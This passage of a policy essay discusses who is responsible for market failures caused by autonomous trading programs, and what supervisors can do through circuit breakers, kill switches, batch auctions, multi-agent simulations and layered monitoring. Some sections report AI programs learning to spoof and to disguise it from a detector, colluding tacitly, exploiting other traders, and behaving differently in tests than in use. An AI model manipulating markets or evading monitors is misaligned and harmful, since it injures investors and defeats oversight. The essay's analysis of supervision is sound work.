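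The ferry company had managers, procedures and money, and it could have changed its safety rules when someone pointed out a danger. List requires a responsible group to have knowledge and control, and to be able to judge right from wrong and act on that judgement. The ten firms have no shared procedure for making such a judgement. They aren't even a group agent, so there is nobody to accuse at the group level. If they set up an association with the power to limit their sales, that association could be responsible for failing to use that power.

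Blaming "the industry" without such an organisation also risks punishing the innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes this as a central worry about blaming groups for harm that only some members directly caused. An eleventh firm that stopped selling as the price fell could reasonably object to sharing the blame.

### Compensation without blame

The savers who sold for almost nothing want their money back, and they may not care who was to blame. The law can already give them more than a strict division of blame would. Friedenberg and Halpern point to joint and several liability, under which an injured person can recover the full loss from any one of the responsible parties, who must then try to collect from the others. Suppose the ten firms are liable for $50 million and three go bankrupt. If each firm owed only its own $5 million, the savers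 would be $15 million short. Under joint and several liability, the seven solvent firms would cover the full amount, paying about $7.1 million each.

That still requires a court to find the firms liable. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. A fund could do the same for market failures. If a $50 million failure happened about once every twenty years, the fund would need $2.5 million a year, or $250,000 from each of the ten firms.

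*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, prefers no-fault insurance to strict liability. List suggested that where an AI system can't be responsible for its actions, its owner or operator might be strictly liable for them. The reply objects that this makes the owner or operator pay in full for harm that, by assumption, wasn't fully their fault. No-fault insurance can compensate patients harmed by medical AI without that unfairness, and it lets society keep using a tool that makes fewer mistakes than doctors.

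The comparison with medicine has a weakness. If every firm pays the same $250,000 whatever its programs do, none saves money by selling more carefully. Charging firms according to the risk they add would help, but someone would have to estimate that risk, which depends on what all the other programs are doing. A fund also doesn't make anyone explain what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that concentrating on who must pay leaves out other useful parts of responsibility, such as the answerability Nissenbaum emphasizes. A firm can owe an explanation of its program's trading even if it owes no money.

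### Holding the system itself responsible

List goes further and argues that an AI system could itself be responsible for what it does. He regards companies as a kind of artificial intelligence made of people instead of electronics, so if a company can be responsible, he sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't be. The machine would have to meet the same conditions, including the ability to make moral judgements and respond to them. In 2021, he thought existing systems fell well short. He proposed that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system or its legal representatives are fit to be held responsible. That responsibility might have to be backed by assets or insurance.

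Owners could use the system to avoid liability. Imagine that a firm puts its trading program into a separate legal entity with $1 million. The program earns $5 million, which the firm withdraws, and then causes $20 million of harm. If only the program is responsible, its victims share $1 million and the firm keeps its profit. Nissenbaum listed blaming the computer as one of four barriers to accountability for much the same reason. List also says that firms must not escape punishment because "the algorithm did it". Requiring the entity to hold $20 million, or insurance for that amount, would protect the victims. But the money would have to come from the firm, and the reply to List argues that when a company holds the funds, this is just ordinary corporate responsibility.

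Making each program responsible would not resolve the ten-firm case either. Every program did what it was supposed to do, so the owners' excuse would apply equally to the programs, and the problem of many hands would now involve ten more parties. A court also could not hold the market as a whole responsible, because a market has no money apart from its participants' money and no way to consider a complaint. List's proposal would matter most for a single system that had evolved without any human designer or operator, which he considers possible. A court might then have nobody else to pursue, although someone would probably still be supplying the computers.

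### Designing, profiting, preventing and repairing

Asking who designed the system doesn't help much in deciding who is responsible for the ten-firm failure, because people designed each program but not the system the programs formed together. Three other questions can still be answered, and people who don't ask them may conclude that nobody has to do anything.

Those who profited may have had no part in the failure. Say a hedge fund that designed nothing and sold nothing bought the savers' shares at the bottom and made $5 million when the price recovered. The exchange was probably best placed to prevent the failure, but it may have made only its usual fees that day. The duty to repair the harm could fall on the ten firms because they added to the risk, on the exchange because it could have limited their sales, or on a compensation fund that they all pay into.

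Taking back the hedge fund's profit would be another way to repair the harm, and it wouldn't require anyone to prove fault. Exchanges did something similar when they cancelled the most absurd trades of the Flash Crash. But the fund kept buying after every other buyer had left, and it may leave too next time if it expects to lose its profit whenever prices fall very far.

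## What can supervisors do about the market as a whole?

Preventing the ten-firm failure would be better than arguing afterwards about who should pay for it. A supervisor who approved each program separately would not prevent it, because each program sells only 10 units and the market can absorb 75.

Testing each new program together with those already in use works better. The first seven pass because the market can absorb the 70 units they sell together. The eighth fails, although it is identical to the others. The supervisor is in effect rationing the total amount of selling, so a better-written program wouldn't help the eighth firm. Approvals can also go out of date. If some buyers leave and the market can absorb only 60 units, the seven approved programs are enough to make the market fail, though none of them has changed.

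In Britain, the main task of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is to identify, monitor and reduce risks to the entire financial system, according to the Bank's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Exchanges already have one tool that acts on a whole market, the circuit breaker, and economists and officials have suggested others.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts or slows trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, American exchanges normally stop trading all shares for 15 minutes. They stop again if the fall reaches 13%, and close for the day if it reaches 20%. A halt gives buyers time to raise money and gives staff time to check whether a price is an error.

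The American evidence on trading halts is fairly encouraging. The E-mini recovered after its five-second pause in 2010. In March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, 7% falls in the index halted American share trading on four days, and the index never reached the 13% threshold for a second halt. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. But nobody knows what would have happened without the halts, and the exchanges were partly judging their own rules.

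China's experience in January 2016 was much worse. A new rule stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in a leading index, and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index triggered both halts. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, and its loss reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

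One explanation is the "magnet effect", in which a price moves towards the level that would trigger a halt because traders hurry to sell before trading stops. Suppose a share has fallen from $100 to $95.50, and trading will halt at $95. An investor who needs cash soon thinks the price is equally likely to recover to $97 or fall to $95. Without a halt, she could still sell at $95, so waiting is worth $96 on average, and she waits. With the halt, she could not sell at $95 and expects to get only $92 when trading resumes. Waiting is then worth $94.50 on average, so she sells at once. If many investors reason this way, their selling pushes the price to $95.

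*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) found a similar effect in a mathematical model of a market that halts after a large fall. In the model, the halt made the share more volatile and raised the chance that its price would reach the threshold. The model explains how the effect can arise but doesn't measure it in a real market. Chinese investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency. China's thresholds were also only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two American thresholds, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had very little time to sell before the second.

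Halting trading in some securities but not others can also distort prices. On 24 August 2015, limits on individual American securities paused trading more than 1,200 times. Some funds then traded far below the value of the shares they held. Arbitrageurs would normally have bought the funds and sold the shares, but they couldn't sell shares that had stopped trading.

Programs that learn may make circuit breakers less reliable, because exchanges publish the thresholds and rarely change them. A program that profits from falling prices could learn to push a share towards a halt. This is speculation, but the program that Mizuta evolved in a simulated market found a comparable way to exploit other traders.

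### Kill switches

A kill switch stops particular programs and leaves the rest of the market open. Trading firms in the EU and Britain must already be able to cancel all their own orders at once. A market-wide switch would let an exchange or a supervisor cut off programs at many firms. Sarah Breeden, then the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether markets need such a safeguard in case faulty AI models cause a "market meltdown" (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*, speech at the ECB's forum in Sintra). She presented the switch as something to explore and gave no evidence of how well it would work.

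One danger is that a switch would remove buyers along with sellers. Say traders want to sell 1,200 contracts and others want to buy 1,000. Programs that use a faulty model are trying to sell 500 of the 1,200 and buy 800 of the 1,000. If a supervisor switches them all off, 700 contracts are still for sale but buyers want only 200, so the shortage of buyers grows from 200 contracts to 500. The switch could also leave some firms exposed if they have bought shares and are about to sell futures to protect themselves.

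The supervisor would also have to know which programs to stop. European order records identify the algorithm behind an order, but they don't show which language model it relied on or whether that model was faulty. Knight Capital's staff spent 45 minutes on a fault in their own software and at one point made it worse by removing the wrong code. An official looking at fifty firms' programs would know much less about each one than Knight's staff knew about theirs.

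An automatic switch would be faster, but it would need a way to recognise a fault. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, considered a program that suddenly changes from buying to selling after a tiny movement in prices. A person would find it extremely difficult to tell whether the change was a mistake or a response to something important. Hall still wanted every such program to have human oversight and a kill switch, because its manager is responsible for it.

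### Batch auctions

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a way to end the race for speed. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and execute them together at a single price, instead of processing them one at a time.

Suppose a market maker offers a share at $10.02, and news raises its value to $10.10. The market maker tries to cancel its offer, while nine equally fast firms try to buy at the old price. The market maker cancels in time only one time in ten. The other nine times, it loses eight cents a share. Its average loss is therefore 7.2 cents a share, which it has to recover by charging its other customers more.

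With an auction every 100 milliseconds, the market maker usually has time to cancel before the interval ends. A rival that can react 0.1 milliseconds sooner has an advantage only when news arrives during one particular 0.1-millisecond stretch of the interval, or 0.1% of the time. Even then, several rivals would have to outbid each other for the share, pushing its price towards $10.10.

Budish and colleagues compared the E-mini with a fund that follows the same index. Profitable gaps between their prices typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 in 2011, as firms paid for faster equipment. The profit from a typical gap hardly changed over that period.

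Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured the races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). They used the London Stock Exchange's message records from 2015, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel, to identify the losers of each race. Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies, had about one race a minute. A typical race lasted five to ten millionths of a second, and races made up about a fifth of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of wins and losses. The races cost investors about $5 for every $100,000 traded, and a market design that eliminated them would cut the cost of liquidity by an estimated 17%.

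This is good evidence that batch auctions would save investors money, but much weaker evidence that they would prevent a crash. In the thirteen and a half minutes the fund company took to sell about 35,000 E-minis in 2010, an exchange could have held 8,100 such auctions, and there still might not have been enough buyers.

Batch auctions wouldn't necessarily prevent tacit collusion either. The programs in Dou and colleagues' experiments traded in rounds with one price per round, and they still learned to collude. Exchanges also earn money by selling fast connections, so they have a reason to oppose batch auctions.

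### Rules that encourage different models

Hall's speech gives an economic reason to expect trading programs to become more alike. He imagined a program called Val, which estimates what assets are worth and trades when their prices are wrong. If Val does better than human traders, investors will move their money to it. Once firms agree on the best way to build such a program, nobody has much reason to fund a different kind.

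Hall compared this to the 1990s, when he started as a trader and funds were hiring mathematicians to copy the methods of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose founders included Nobel prize winners. The fund nearly collapsed in 1998, and the Federal Reserve coordinated its rescue. Hall called his expectation an intuition and thought AI might increase diversity at first. Programs that use different data and time horizons could also remain distinct.

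The earlier example of 100 programs that each misjudge a share's value by about $1 helps show how much a diversity of models can reduce error. With a correlation of 0.2 between any two programs' errors, the average of their estimates was off by about 46 cents. If 50 programs instead use one model and 50 use another, unrelated model, the correlation stays at 0.2 within each group but is zero between the groups, and the average is off by about 33 cents.

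A supervisor might therefore limit how much trading can depend on one supplier's model, or require more capital from firms whose positions closely resemble everyone else's. But two suppliers may have trained their models on largely the same text. If the correlation between the two groups is 0.15 instead of zero, the average is off by about 43 cents, and the rule achieves very little. Clients would also lose money if firms had to use worse models just to be different.

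Some safety rules could make programs more alike. Hall suggested training programs to follow regulators' rule books, as the AI company Anthropic had trained a model to follow a written "constitution". He recommended that each firm adapt the rules to its own model. If every firm copied the same crisis instructions, their programs might all react the same way in a crisis. Hall pointed out that similar risk limits can already make programs sell at the same time.

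### Testing many firms' programs together

Hall also wanted firms to test trading programs in simulated markets with other learning programs. A supervisor could do this for the ten firms:

1. Collect a working copy of every firm's program.
2. Connect the copies to a simulated exchange, with other traders who buy and sell for ordinary reasons.
3. Lower the price suddenly and record what each program does.
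4. Repeat the test with fewer buyers, different news and different combinations of programs.
5. Change one thing at a time, such as a limit on each firm's sales, and see whether the market still fails.

The test would show that eight of the programs are too many if they sell together, which inspecting each one separately would not show. According to Breeden, the Bank of England has already run a version with people. Participants respond to an imaginary crisis, learn what the others did, and respond again. In *Modernising money and markets* (May 2026), Breeden said the Bank was also working with international partners on simulations of trading agents.

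That work includes Project Logos, a collaboration between the Bank, Germany's Bundesbank and the BIS's innovation centre. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which agents built on language models act as portfolio managers. Researchers will compare how these agents and managers that follow fixed rules divide their money, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. They will also test the agents under stress and try ways to influence their behaviour, according to a poster, BIS's *Project Logos*.

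The project has not yet reported whether the agents herd. BIS listed it as ongoing in June 2026 and gave no findings. In late November, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) still described it as in progress. The *Ex Machina* experiments suggest that such tests can be informative, because runs on the simulated fund depended on how the programs learned and what information they received.

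Project Logos uses agents that researchers built, so even a clear result would not show how real firms' programs behave. To test those programs, a supervisor would need firms to hand over valuable secrets and send a new copy of the program after every important change. Breeden also cited evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in use. If firms had to pass the simulation before trading, they would probably tailor their programs to it.

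Supervisors could also test the underlying AI models. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for more international cooperation on testing new models before and after their release. Such testing could catch a flaw that many firms would otherwise share. But testing a model in isolation has the same weakness as approving each trading program in isolation.

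### Programs that supervise programs

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose using software to supervise trading programs continuously. They argue that existing checks assume a model stays much the same after its owner has tested it, whereas newer systems can keep learning and affect each other. Their framework has four layers:

- **Next to each program**, a module monitors its behaviour and can slow or isolate it within milliseconds. It also keeps a permanent record of every intervention.
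- **Within each firm**, other modules combine these records with information such as the firm's positions and limits. Staff can then spot several programs failing together.
- **At the regulator**, software collects anonymous data from many firms and searches for collusion or threats to stability that no single firm could see.
- **At independent auditors**, further modules check the system from outside.

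These modules could range from simple fixed rules to AI agents. Kurshan and colleagues want them to vary in design and to overlap, so that a single error or attack doesn't disable them all.

Firms might refuse to share their positions, so the proposal includes secure multiparty computation, a way to calculate a combined result without revealing anyone's figures. In a simple version, the first of the ten firms secretly picks a random number, such as 437, adds its own planned sales of 10, and passes 447 to the second firm. Each firm adds its sales and passes on the total. The tenth returns 537 to the first, which subtracts 437 and reports 100 to the supervisor. The supervisor learns that planned sales exceed the 75 units the market can absorb, but not how much each firm plans to sell. The method fails if firms lie, and the firms on either side of another could work out its sales by comparing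 the totals they sent and received.

Kurshan and colleagues illustrate the framework with spoofing, and claim in their summary that the case study shows the layers isolating harmful behaviour in real time. But they did not simulate the framework. They describe earlier experiments by other researchers and by Byrd, and suggest where the solutions might fit.

In one of those experiments, a program that generated orders learned to spoof and to disguise it as ordinary market making. Researchers then trained a second program to detect spoofing, and eventually the first could avoid detection only by making markets without spoofing. In another, a program rewarded only for profit discovered spoofing by itself. Byrd added feedback that discouraged actions resembling known examples of spoofing, and the program then spoofed much less often.

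These results support the layer next to each program, at least for a kind of manipulation that researchers already know how to recognise. They don't test the regulator's layer, the one that would matter for the ten firms. In the spoofing example, that layer would record suspicious patterns and refer any that continued to a person to investigate. This might work against collusion that lasts for months, but the investigation would start too late to stop a crash that lasts minutes.

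### What the Bank of England has said

The Bank's officials have often warned about what AI trading could do in the future, and these warnings are easy to mistake for reports of current danger. Hall's May 2024 speech was explicitly about the future. Besides Val, he imagined Flo, a program that predicts other traders' behaviour and might learn to make a crisis worse because it profits from one. He said he wasn't seeing such risks in the market at the time, and that he was giving his own views.

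In April 2025, the Financial Policy Committee said in *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* that AI could make markets more efficient, but could also lead firms to act in ways that together made the system less stable. That October, Hall told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no current risk to the whole system from AI in financial markets, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

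In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to potentially serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. In April, Breeden rejected the charge in a letter that described the Bank's plans to test for herding (Insurance Journal, 2026). That same month, the Financial Policy Committee judged that advanced AI was not yet a systemic risk.

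In her Sintra speech on 30 June, Breeden said that trading firms at the time mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. She warned that agents might in future respond to the same triggers and amplify a crisis.

A week later, the Bank of England reported in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) for July that advances in AI had already increased the danger from cyberattacks and operational failures. It did not link that increase to trading agents. The Bank also warned that a fall in the share prices of AI companies could spread, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). That could happen even if people did all the trading.

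In November, Hall again raised possible risks, saying that autonomous trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

The Bank of England went further in describing present problems in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November. The committee wrote that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics", the way agents affect each other. It connected these developments to cyber and operational risks. According to Business Quarter, the committee still considered the use of AI agents in the most important financial functions to be limited. The committee also warned that widespread use could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if every system did what its owner intended.

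In October, the Bank and the FCA published a survey that gives some idea of how much freedom firms allow their agents. Of the firms that answered in full, 22% used agents with conditional autonomy and 2% used agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) puts the number of full responses at 105, so that is about 23 firms and two firms. The percentages don't show how many of those agents trade.

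### The case against new rules

Seers reports in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* that the Bank maintained for years that existing rules were sufficient to deal with AI. Breeden suggested in a speech that this might change, saying that the rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that people can't realistically approve everything an agent does.

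The FCA has been more cautious. According to Legal 500, FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi told the Treasury Committee in October 2026 that the priority was to make full use of existing powers. A good argument for this is that a firm is responsible for its trading program whether the program uses a language model or a trading rule from 1995. A regulation that applied only to AI would have to define AI, and firms could redesign or relabel their programs to avoid it. Officials would also be guessing at dangers that have mostly appeared in simulations.

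New rules also cost money. Suppose each firm must spend $500,000 a year on monitoring. That is 0.05% of annual revenue for a firm that takes in $1 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $5 million. If the smaller firms leave, the market loses some of the diversity that the rule may have been meant to protect.

False alarms could be an even bigger problem. Suppose a detector for dangerous market behaviour catches 95% of real cases and gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. If a real case happens once in ten years, or about 2,500 trading days, officials will get about 25 false alarms for each real case. Halting trading every time would do a lot of harm for little benefit, but if officials learn to ignore the detector, they will probably ignore the real case too. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% of ordinary days would still leave two or three for each real case.

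These objections are strongest against AI-specific rules and automatic intervention. They are weaker against market-wide rules in general, because a rule can cover the whole market without mentioning AI. A circuit breaker halts trading by people and programs alike, and a batch auction would treat orders from both the same way. Supervisors can therefore follow the principle that rules should apply whatever technology a firm uses, and still do more than supervise firms one by one.

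Gathering information is also less burdensome than restricting trade. The FCA plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500. But a firm can report only what it notices. If seven of the ten firms sold on the same afternoon, the market would absorb the 70 units, and each firm might think it had been an ordinary day. Only someone who could see all the sales would know how close the market had come to failing.
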